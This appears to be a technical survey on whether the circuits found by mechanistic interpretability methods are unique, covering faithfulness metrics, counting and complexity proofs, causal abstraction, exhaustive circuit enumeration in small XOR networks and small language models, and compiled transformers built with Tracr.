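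In that competition, the averaging method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. A single family of circuits cannot have both scores, because an average faithfulness (CPR) of 2.43 implies an average distance from 1 (CMD) of at least 1.43. The method must therefore have supplied different circuits for the two scores. Changing the target was enough to change the circuit, even with the model, task and search method held fixed.

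Matryoshka Attribution led on CPR in September 2026. Arora and colleagues report an average of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A perfect copy of the model would score about 1, so most of that lead must come from circuits that favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits inflate CPR. They also acknowledge that CPR gives too much weight to large circuits, because the range from 50% to 100% of the network makes up half the area. Their alternative measure, compactness, counts how often a circuit favours the right answer and gives equal weight to each proportional increase in size. Matryoshka Attribution also does well on compactness.

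The ranking changes under CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared Matryoshka's published circuits with those from its own method, JuntaLearner, which patches groups of components together. JuntaLearner had the better CMD on the benchmark's public test data after a single untuned run. CMD is the more relevant score for someone who wants a circuit that behaves like the model, and a high CPR can indicate that the search left out components that lower the model's performance.

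## Mathematical arguments about uniqueness

None of these searches can show that the subnetwork it returns is the only one. A proof might show that alternatives must exist, or how hard it would be to rule them out.

### Counting subsets

Chen and colleagues argue that alternative subnetworks must exist. Their proof uses the pigeonhole principle. If there are more subnetworks than possible effects on the output, at least two subnetworks must have the same effect.

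Suppose a researcher runs the model on $N$ prompts and records $m$ numbers from each output, such as the logits of the two names. That makes $D = Nm$ numbers in all. The proof assigns each edge $e$ a vector $v_e$ of length $D$, which lists the edge's effect on each number. It assumes that effects add up, so a subnetwork $C$ has the total effect

$$S(C) = \sum_{e \in C} v_e$$

If no edge changes any number by more than $B$, a subnetwork of $k$ edges changes each number by at most $kB$ in either direction. Now round every entry of the total to the nearest multiple of a tolerance $\delta$. The number of possible rounded totals is at most

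$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2kB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

A graph with $n$ edges has $\binom{n}{k}$ subsets of size $k$. If this count exceeds $K$, the number of possible rounded totals, two subsets must round to the same total, so their effects differ by at most $\delta$ on every number. In the three-connection network, A and B round to the same total because each adds 2 to the score.

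Similar effects guarantee the same answer only if the model's top token leads the runner-up by enough. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest such lead, in logits, on any prompt. If no logit moves by more than $\rho$, the lead shrinks by at most $2\rho$, so the top token stays the same whenever $\rho < \gamma/2$. This margin condition is hard to meet because $\gamma$ comes from the worst prompt. GPT-2 small gets 0.7% of IOI sentences wrong, so its top two tokens are probably nearly tied on some others.

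Two subsets that collide might differ by a single edge, so the proof needs a second count to guarantee low overlap. Two subsets of $k$ edges that share $t$ of them have an overlap of $t/(2k - t)$. Keeping this at or below a limit $\tau$ means sharing at most $t_\tau = \lfloor 2\tau k/(1+\tau) \rfloor$ edges. For any given subset, the number of others that share more than this is

$$V = \sum_{t > t_\tau} \binom{k}{t}\binom{n-k}{k-t}$$

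If more than $1 + V$ subsets round to the same total, some pair among them must have an overlap of $\tau$ or less. At least one rounded total is shared by at least $\binom{n}{k}/K$ subsets, so such a pair exists whenever $\binom{n}{k}/K > 1 + V$.

### The count for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, which gives roughly $10^{1{,}937}$ subsets of 1,000 edges. Suppose the largest effect of any edge equals the tolerance, $B = \delta$. Each of the $D$ recorded numbers then has up to 2,001 possible rounded values, and the subsets outnumber the rounded totals only if $2001^D$ is below $10^{1{,}937}$.

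| What the count guarantees | Largest $D$ (prompts × numbers per prompt) |
|---|---|
| two different subnetworks with similar effects | 586 |
| the same, with an overlap of at most 10% | 26 |
| the same, with an overlap of at most 5% | 6 |

A researcher who records only the logit difference can therefore use 586 prompts before the first guarantee fails, but only six if the overlap must be 5% or less. The ratio of the largest effect $B$ to the tolerance $\delta$ matters much less. The first limit falls to 450 if the ratio is 10 and rises to 841 if it is 0.1. The formal margin condition uses the logits of the whole vocabulary, which has 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, so a single prompt exceeds every limit in the table.

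Low overlap is hard to guarantee, even though two random subsets of this size overlap by only 1.6%. The guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which the subsets with a given effect are all variations on one design.

The proof also uses a coarser graph than the experiments, with one edge for each head and each MLP block, or 156 edges for GPT-2 small. With so few edges, the first guarantee never extends beyond $D = 21$, whatever the size of the subnetwork. Alternatives can exist even where the count does not guarantee them, so none of this is evidence that the subnetwork is unique.

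### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with the model

Two subnetworks that collide have similar effects on the output, but they may not behave like the full model. Suppose the three-connection network had a second connection that, like C, added 0.5. The two would collide, but both would fail the task.

Chen and colleagues close this gap by assuming, among other conditions, that the logits of any pruned network stay within $\delta$ of the full model's. Taken literally, this condition covers even the network with no edges left, so it makes every subnetwork faithful before the counting argument starts. They later state that both colliding subnetworks are close to the full model, but their earlier steps bound only the distance between the two subnetworks. The theorem is weaker than the claims in the surrounding text because its premises include the existence of two low-overlap subsets with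 matching effects. The counting lemmas give conditions under which such a pair exists.

There is also a slip in the formula for a subnetwork's output. It adds the effects of the kept edges to the output of the full model, which already includes them. A consistent version would subtract the effects of the removed edges from the full model's output $z$:

$$z_C \approx z - \sum_{e \notin C} v_e$$

The collision still occurs after this correction, because the effects of the kept and removed edges always add up to the same total. However, the corrected formula shows that faithfulness requires the effects of about 31,500 removed edges to nearly cancel on every prompt, which the counting argument does not guarantee.

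The count of close relatives is useful even without the rest of the proof because it holds for any collection of subsets. It applies directly to the faithful ones, with no rounding and no assumption about how effects combine. If more than about one in $10^{87}$ of the 1,000-edge subsets of GPT-2 small were faithful, two of them would have to overlap by 10% or less. This threshold is very low, but the proof gives no lower bound on the share of subsets that are faithful. Random sampling could establish one only if faithful subsets were common enough to appear in a sample.

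### Effects that don't add up

The proof approximates each edge's effect using a slope measured at the full model, much as edge attribution patching does. This is reasonable for small changes, but reducing the model to a 1,000-edge subnetwork is a large change that removes 97% of the edges.

Suppose two connections are in series, and let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the first and second connections are present and 0 if they are removed. A signal of size 1 gets through only if both are present, so the output is $y = ab$. In the full network, the slope of $y$ with respect to each variable is 1. The linear estimate of the output after removing one connection is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$, which is correct, but after removing both it is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, while the true output is still 0. With ten connections in series, the estimate after removing them all is $-9$.

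Chen and colleagues assume that the linear estimate has a small error for every subnetwork they consider. They add that the estimate would be exact if each neuron stayed in the same linear regime. But the estimate fails for the two connections above even though they are linear, because their effects multiply. The same happens along any path through several components of a transformer.

The proof therefore makes it plausible that a large graph has many near-equivalent subsets, but it doesn't show that those subsets can do the task. Chen and colleagues' experimental finding of low-overlap pairs doesn't depend on the proof, because they tested the pairs by running the pruned model.

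### How hard the search is

Another approach is to ask how much computation it takes to find a network's smallest subnetwork, or to count them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, answered this for multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts. They call a subnetwork sufficient if it gives the full network's output with all other neurons removed, either for one given input or for every possible input.

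| Query | One given input | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient subnetwork of at most $u$ neurons? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many sufficient subnetworks are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Do some $k$ neurons include at least one from every sufficient subnetwork? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient subnetwork, of any size, that has no smaller one inside it | open | open |
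| Find a sufficient subnetwork, of any size, and one neuron it can't lose | polynomial time | open |

A problem is called tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hard problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. If a problem is NP-complete, an algorithm can still check a proposed answer in polynomial time. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ probably contains harder problems, because even checking an answer can require ruling out a failure on every input. #P is the class of problems that count the solutions to NP problems.

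The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if its weights or the size of the subnetwork are limited. Finding a nearly smallest subnetwork is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, again unless P = NP or a similar conjecture fails, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a subnetwork within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and efficient algorithms can't achieve approximation factors arbitrarily close to 1.

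The counting result is the most relevant to uniqueness. Adolfi and colleagues wanted to know whether good subnetworks are common enough for a search to find one by chance, but an exact count would also show whether there is only one. Checking whether there is one or several could in principle be easier than finding the exact number, so the result doesn't show how hard it is to check uniqueness.

Their definition of a necessary circuit, the third query in the table, corresponds to the blocking sets described earlier, such as A and B together in the three-connection network. A necessary circuit can therefore exist even when the subnetworks have no core.

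The last query in the table is the weakest. Its answer is a quasi-minimal subnetwork, meaning one that contains at least one part whose removal breaks it. If we remove parts from the full network one at a time, in any order, it works at the start and fails once it is empty, so some single removal must break it. Binary search finds such a removal in about 15 tests for 32,500 parts. The subnetwork that remains just before that removal is quasi-minimal, but it can still contain many useless parts.

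Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why published circuits often contain superfluous parts and why the performance of automated searches varies so much between tasks. ACDC, for example, runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal subnetworks in general, though it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. The explanation is plausible, but the theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but judge that the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

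Some restricted questions can still be answered in practice. For example, one can check whether a network can withstand the loss of any combination of neurons from a small list by testing every combination. A list of 20 neurons requires about a million tests, however large the rest of the network is.

### When uniqueness is easy to check

A faithfulness test is monotonic if a subnetwork that passes still passes when parts are added. Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, one pass of greedy removal, the basic procedure behind ACDC, always ends with a passing subnetwork that contains no smaller passing subnetwork. A network can have several such subnetworks, and the order of removal determines which one the procedure finds.

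Monotonicity also makes uniqueness easy to check. Let $R$ be the set of parts that each make the full network fail when removed alone. Every passing subnetwork must contain all of $R$, so if $R$ itself passes, it is the only minimal passing subnetwork. If $R$ fails, any minimal passing subnetwork contains some part outside $R$. The full network still passes without that part, so another minimal passing subnetwork omits it.

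In the three-connection network, no single removal brings the score down to 1, so $R$ is empty. The empty set fails, so there are several answers. If the score must instead stay within 1 of the full network's 4.5, $R$ consists of A and B. Together they score 4 and pass, so they are the only minimal answer. For GPT-2 small, the check would take about 32,500 tests, roughly as much computation as running ACDC.

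The usual faithfulness tests aren't monotonic. Negative name movers lower the logit difference, so adding one to an IOI circuit that passes could make it fail. In the exclusive-or network described earlier, $v_1$ computes the right output alone but not together with $v_2$. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found that removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete under the criteria Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit. It also found that a circuit that is faithful, complete and minimal can contain smaller circuits that meet all three criteria.

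Hadad and colleagues design a test that is monotonic under certain conditions. A subnetwork must match the full network for every input in a range and for every combination of stand-in values that the rest of the network could take over such a range. Adding a part then replaces a stand-in value with a computed one, which the test has already covered. On small image classifiers, software that proves properties of neural networks took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit to certify the requirement about stand-in values, while an ordinary search took less than a second. Circuits found by substituting zeros met that requirement only 38% to 58% of the time. Current verification software can't yet handle large language models.

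### Different weights, same function

Mathematicians have studied a related question for much longer, which is whether a network's function determines its weights. Write a network with one hidden layer as

$$f(x) = W_2\,\eta(W_1 x)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights and $\eta$ is applied to each neuron separately. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves $f$ unchanged. A layer of 10 neurons therefore has up to $10!$, or about 3.6 million, equivalent arrangements.

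Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, for $\eta$. These networks also have a rescaling symmetry, because for any $\lambda > 0$

$$w\,\max(0, z) = \frac{w}{\lambda}\,\max(0, \lambda z)$$

so one can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call a network's weights identifiable if these two symmetries are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. They prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has identifiable weight settings, and that these settings fill a region of the space of possible weights. The number of independent ways to vary the function therefore equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron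 has one free scale. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters, counting biases, so its function can vary in 10 independent ways.

Grillo and Montúfar construct networks that no smaller version of the same architecture can reproduce, but whose weights can still change continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. These networks also fill a region of weight space. Removing every surplus neuron is therefore not enough to make the weights identifiable.

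Even more choices of weights give the same results when only a narrow set of inputs matters. If two inputs are always equal, for example, a neuron can use either one. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) analyses such cases in networks designed so that their neurons are not interchangeable, for instance by fixing some of their weights. Even in these networks, all the neurons in a layer may be able to compute the same functions on its inputs if those inputs vary in only a few directions. Separate training runs can then place the same feature in different neurons. This happens less often when some neurons need much larger weights than others to compute the feature, because training tends to favour small weights.

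These results concern different sets of weights that compute the same function, whereas a search for subnetworks examines one fixed set of weights. Swapping or rescaling neurons turns each sufficient subnetwork into a matching one in the new network, so their number stays the same.

Even if a network's weights are identifiable, its subnetworks may not be. For example, suppose a network computes $2\max(0, x_1) + 2\max(0, x_2)$ and succeeds if the result exceeds 1. Its function determines its weights, up to swapping and rescaling. But on a task where both inputs always equal 1, either neuron is enough, so the network has two sufficient subnetworks with no neuron in common. The findings of Bürgin and colleagues suggest a closer parallel. When inputs are generated from a few templates, as in IOI, subnetworks that would disagree on other text may be indistinguishable on the task.

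### One network, many algorithms

An explanation usually claims that certain parts of the network suffice and also states what algorithm they carry out. Causal abstraction is a common way to test the claim about the algorithm, by comparing interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to a simple algorithm for IOI. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to pick the answer. An invertible alignment map translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. The experimenter replaces those coordinates with their values from another sentence, translates the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of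 these interventions in which the network outputs the same answer as the algorithm would after the same replacement.

Researchers normally restrict the map to linear functions, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any network that solves a task can be aligned with any algorithm for it. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activations leading to each possible output. It also requires that the inputs be countable and that the network have enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Because each input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It matches the swapped values to the inputs they came from and supplies activations that make the remaining layers give the required answer.

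This proves only that a suitable map exists, and that map might memorise its inputs and fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps and tested them on held-out examples. The maps reached 100% accuracy on IOI in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

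The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. Flexible maps worked almost perfectly in all three. However, one algorithm, which copies the first input and does everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible ones were too small.

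Restricting maps to linear functions rules out many of these alignments, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Without some restriction, a successful alignment is poor evidence that a network implements any particular algorithm.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

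Two subnetworks with different parts might run the same algorithm, but this is hard to check without a description of the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid the need for a description by treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for this equivalence, based on how similar the networks' internal activations are.

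Their procedure, called Congruity, starts with two models and makes variants of each by altering components outside its known circuit. These changes should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. Over $n$ rounds it makes this comparison once from each side and counts the number of times $c$ that the same model's variant is closer. The score is

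$$1 - \left|\frac{c}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models are indistinguishable, each model's own variants are closer to each other about half the time, and both $c/n$ and the score are near 1. If each model's own variants are always closer, $c/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. However, $c/n$ is also 1 when one model's variants are always closer to each other and the other model's never are, even though the models are easy to tell apart.

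Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The score reflects degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

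Earlier research had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for IOI and that Pythia models of various sizes use another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. However, two of the Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, for reasons that remain unclear.

This lets researchers ask whether two models share an algorithm even when their circuits have different numbers of parts. But the procedure must start from a circuit, which determines the components it may alter. If a model has several working subnetworks, altering everything outside one of them may damage the others, and starting from a different subnetwork could produce different variants and a different score.

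## Listing every subnetwork in very small networks

The proofs do not establish how many faithful subnetworks a trained network has. In a network with only a few neurons, one can try every subset and count the faithful ones. Méloux and colleagues did this with small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions. Their main example is exclusive-or (XOR), whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

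### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues sort the field's methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit and then works out what its parts compute. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for the neurons that carry it out, as in causal abstraction. Both can produce more than one explanation. The first may find several circuits for a task or several interpretations of one circuit, and the second may find several algorithms that fit the network or several places where one algorithm fits.

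Circuit-first searches need a test of whether a circuit $C$ gives the same answers as the full network $M$. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the two disagree:

$$\mathrm{err}(C) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x) \neq M(x)\big]$$

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs just four right answers for an error of zero.

The researcher then has to read the circuit as a set of logic gates. This takes a mapping that labels each neuron's activations as 0 or 1 and assigns each neuron a gate. The mapping is consistent if, on every input, each gate gives the same value as its neuron's label. A hand-built XOR network with two hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have several consistent mappings:

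$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If any positive activation counts as 1, $h_1$ computes OR, $h_2$ computes AND, and the output gate could equally be "$h_1$ and not $h_2$" or "$h_1$ XOR $h_2$". These two gates differ only when $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$, which never occurs in the table.

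The analyst also chooses the cutoff between 0 and 1. If $h_1$ counts as 1 only when it reaches 2, it computes AND, as $h_2$ does. That mapping is inconsistent, because the inputs 0, 0 and 0, 1 then give the hidden units the same labels but produce different outputs. In other networks, more than one cutoff may work. Li and Kratsios (2026) found that only about 10% of the hidden units in ordinary multilayer perceptrons trained on truth tables take just two values. Describing most of the other units as logic gates requires choosing a cutoff.

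### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

Algorithm-first searches use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the measure that Sutter and colleagues applied to language models. Let $N$ be the neurons that the researcher matches to a variable $V$ of the algorithm $A$. Each test copies the values of $N$ and $V$ from a run on a source input $s$ into a run on a base input $b$. Over a set $P$ of such pairs,

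$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[M_{N\leftarrow N(s)}(b) = A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big]$$

This measure separates the two readings of the hand-built network. With 0, 0 as the base, copying $h_2$ from the run on 1, 1 gives $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$, the combination that never occurred before. The output is then $y = -2$. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1, the network's answer is 0. "$h_1$ and not $h_2$" also gives 0, but "$h_1$ XOR $h_2$" gives 1. Across every pair of inputs and both neurons, the "and not" reading matches the network on all 32 possible swaps, while the XOR reading fails on two, for an accuracy of 94%.

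Swapping values is therefore a stricter test than checking normal runs, but it still didn't narrow the explanations to one in the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained.

### The count for one XOR network

Méloux and colleagues worked through an example network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network has 18 connections, and therefore $2^{18}$, or 262,144, subsets of connections. Among these, they found 85 circuits with zero error. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as logic gates, so more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation account for the network's behavior on its four possible inputs.

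For the algorithm-first strategy, they tried only two candidate algorithms. They found 159 mappings that were both perfect, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and minimal, meaning that no neuron could be removed. A researcher who tested one of these algorithms and found a perfect match would have good evidence that the network can be described by that algorithm, but no reason to think that the matched neurons were the only ones that fit.

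The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from 2 to 5 neurons, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Some growth is unavoidable, because wider networks have more subsets of connections to count. With two inputs, two hidden layers and one output, a network of width 2 has 10 connections and one of width 5 has 40, so the number of subsets grows from about a thousand to about a trillion. The medians therefore show that a search has far more working subsets to find in a wide network, but not that a randomly chosen subset is more likely to work.

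### Harder tasks leave fewer alternatives

Méloux and colleagues also trained networks on several Boolean functions at once. This lowered the counts, but adding functions beyond about four lowered them no further. A plausible explanation for the drop is that a network computing more functions has less spare capacity for duplicate mechanisms.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, examined which conditions produce alternative circuits. The researchers trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean tasks while varying the architecture and the training method. Wider hidden layers again led to many more equivalent circuits. Task complexity was also a strong predictor of redundancy. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits. This fits the idea of spare capacity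 and suggests that a long list of circuits can consist of variations on a single pathway.

In the study, two methods that encourage sparsity during training, L1 regularisation and orthogonalisation, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. L1 regularisation penalises the total absolute size of the weights, and orthogonalisation pushes weight vectors towards right angles with one another. The weak correlation is surprising because a network with fewer strong connections has fewer subsets worth considering.

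### Trying to choose between rivals

If several circuits pass the usual tests, stricter tests might eliminate all but one. The forum writer unruly abstractions tried stricter tests in a series of posts about small networks trained on logic gates. An exhaustive search of an XOR network again found several circuits with perfect accuracy, many of which did not contain one another. They kept different neurons, and each set of neurons also allowed several choices of connections.

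*How Far Can Observation Take Us*, the second post, compares the circuits by their outputs alone. The two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44, both gave the right answer on all four standard inputs. Adding noise to the inputs made every circuit begin to disagree with the full network, but did not clearly separate these two. For one input, circuit 44's raw outputs seemed closer to the full network's, yet circuit 34 matched the network's final answer more often. Inputs far outside the training range, such as 0, 10 instead of 0, 1, did not show which circuit was the better match either.

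The outcome also depended on how the full network had been trained. The original network was trained on noisy inputs. In a second network, trained almost without noise, the circuits differed more from one another, but circuit 44 did better than circuit 47 under noise and worse on distant inputs. Some circuits outperformed the full network under noise. Training with so little noise had left the network's behaviour largely unconstrained away from the four standard inputs, so a circuit's match with that behaviour was weak evidence about how the network computes XOR.

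The author then changed the activations of individual neurons in the original network and checked whether each circuit responded as the full network did. Circuit 34 did slightly better than the others when the changed neuron belonged to the circuit and its new value was within the normal range. Extreme values didn't help distinguish the circuits, probably because they pushed the neurons to the flat ends of their activation function, where all the circuits behave alike. When neurons outside a circuit were given extreme values, none of the circuits matched the full network. Circuit 34 had the best average over all these tests, but its lead was too small to convince the author.

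*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, reports a clearer result. The author ran the network on a clean input and a corrupted one, then combined activations from both runs. Four scores came out of this:

- Sufficiency: does copying the circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run restore the answer?
- Necessity: does copying its corrupted activations into the clean run destroy the answer?
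- Completeness: does the answer stay lost when only the rest of the network gets its clean activations back?
- Independence: does the answer survive when the rest of the network gets corrupted activations?

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only Circuit 34 had the top scores for completeness and independence. The tests that acted on the rest of the network therefore distinguished the candidates. This supports testing the rest of the network as well as the circuit, much as DiscoGP's completeness loss does.

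But the result identified only a set of neurons. When the author compared different choices of connections among the neurons of circuit 34, they all got the same scores, even though some of these choices were not subsets of one another. So it may be possible to identify which neurons matter without identifying which of their connections do. The experiment covers one small network, and the circuit with the highest score may not be the only one that passes a fixed standard. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that some ties can be broken and that others remain after every test the author tried.

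### Near-duplicates and the smallest circuit

The large counts may include many circuits that are nearly the same. A circuit with useless parts can still have zero error, so a list of zero-error circuits can include one circuit several times with different useless parts attached. Méloux and colleagues' definition of incompatible explanations also counts the same algorithm in two overlapping places as two explanations.

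The exclusive-or network from Hadad and colleagues is small enough to show how much this can matter. Its six components have 64 subsets. As a reminder, $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, the right answer; $v_2$ and $v_3$ output $x_1$; $v_4$ and $v_5$ output $x_1 \oplus x_2$; and $v_6$ outputs 0. A subset computes $x_2$ in either of two cases:

- it contains $v_1$, an even number of $v_2$ and $v_3$, and an even number of $v_4$ and $v_5$;
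- it lacks $v_1$ and contains exactly one of $v_2$ and $v_3$ and exactly one of $v_4$ and $v_5$.

Each case allows four combinations, and $v_6$ can be present or absent, so 16 subsets work. Only five of them contain no smaller working subset: $\{v_1\}$, $\{v_2, v_4\}$, $\{v_2, v_5\}$, $\{v_3, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$. The four pairs all do the same calculation with interchangeable parts, so the five minimal subsets use only two methods: reading $x_2$ directly or recovering it from $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$.

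The XOR counts from Méloux and colleagues might shrink in a similar way. The definition of equivalence from Sun and Toneva ignores where an algorithm sits, so under it the 159 mappings would reduce to at most two interpretations. For someone who only wants to know the algorithm, the ambiguity is then much smaller than the headline number. It remains large for someone who wants to know which neurons to edit. (Méloux and colleagues themselves leave open whether an explanation has to be unique to be useful.)

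Removing duplicates does not solve the problem, though. The minimality condition already applied to the 159 mappings, and the two methods in Hadad and colleagues' network are different calculations by any reasonable standard.

The smallest circuit can be a poor guide to what the full network depends on. In Hadad and colleagues' network, the only smallest circuit is $\{v_1\}$, but removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ from the full network makes its output wrong. The smallest circuit therefore leaves out four components that the full network needs. There can also be more than one smallest circuit. In the three-connection network, A and B are equally small, and unruly abstractions found perfect XOR circuits with the same neurons and the same number of connections but different wiring.

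There is also no obvious reason why training should favour the smallest mechanism. Gradient descent lowers the error on the training data, and a calculation spread over six neurons may do this as well as one that uses two. Preferring small circuits makes explanations easier to understand, but that preference is the researcher's choice and not a finding about the network.

### Are tiny networks typical?

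The more serious objection is that an XOR network has too much capacity for its task. Two hidden neurons are enough, as the hand-built example shows, and the network Méloux and colleagues examined had six. The task also tests a circuit on only four yes-or-no questions. There are just 16 possible ways to answer them, so many of the network's 262,144 subsets must give the same answers. With 100 such questions there would be $2^{100}$ possible ways, and a wrong circuit would be much less likely to pass by luck.

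Larger models have more subsets as well as harder tasks, so they could have either more or fewer circuits than tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues also examined a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and reported 3,209 circuits, so the ambiguity is not limited to tasks with four inputs. The forum series gives a different reason for studying tiny networks. If a method can't identify the right circuit where a researcher can list every candidate, there is reason to doubt its results in a large model. That is a good argument against relying on the method, but it is not evidence about how many circuits the large model contains.

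Yavuz applied exhaustive listing to real language models by restricting the list to 12 neurons. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in activations from a run on the first step alone, whose answer is Simba, changed the final answer from Scar to Simba. For each question, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Copying activations into 12 randomly chosen neurons never changed an answer.

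| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons change the answer | Median size of the smallest sufficient group | Questions with two disjoint sufficient groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 2 | 7 |

Disjoint groups were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by how far the logit of the right answer exceeded that of the first-step answer. When this margin was below 4, 13 of 15 questions had disjoint groups, compared with 4 of 13 when it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff after looking at some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. It makes sense, though, because a small margin takes only a few neurons to overcome, and two separate groups of two are easier to find than two separate groups of six.

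A list of 12 neurons also can't contain two non-overlapping sufficient groups if the smallest sufficient group has more than six neurons. This was the case for the *Lion King* question in Llama, where the smallest group had eight neurons, and in Gemma, where it had seven. A second group may exist among the thousands of neurons that Yavuz left out. Near-duplicates are a problem here too. For the same question in Qwen, Yavuz checked the generated text for four different groups of four neurons, and all four groups contained the same two neurons.

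Studies of whole circuits in larger models disagree about how much the alternatives differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable.

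## Networks whose working parts are known in advance or kept sparse

A network with thousands of connections has too many subsets of connections to list. Researchers can instead build a network around a circuit they have chosen and check whether a search finds it. They can also train a network with so few connections that its circuits are easy to trace.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) turns a program into a transformer's weights without training. It produced the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues tested. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions each position reads from and averages their values, as an attention head does.

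The program that computes the share of characters so far that are "x" needs one operation of each kind. It marks each character with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not, then averages the marks up to the current position. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
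3. Translate each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-built ones.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each runs after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and stack the blocks.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

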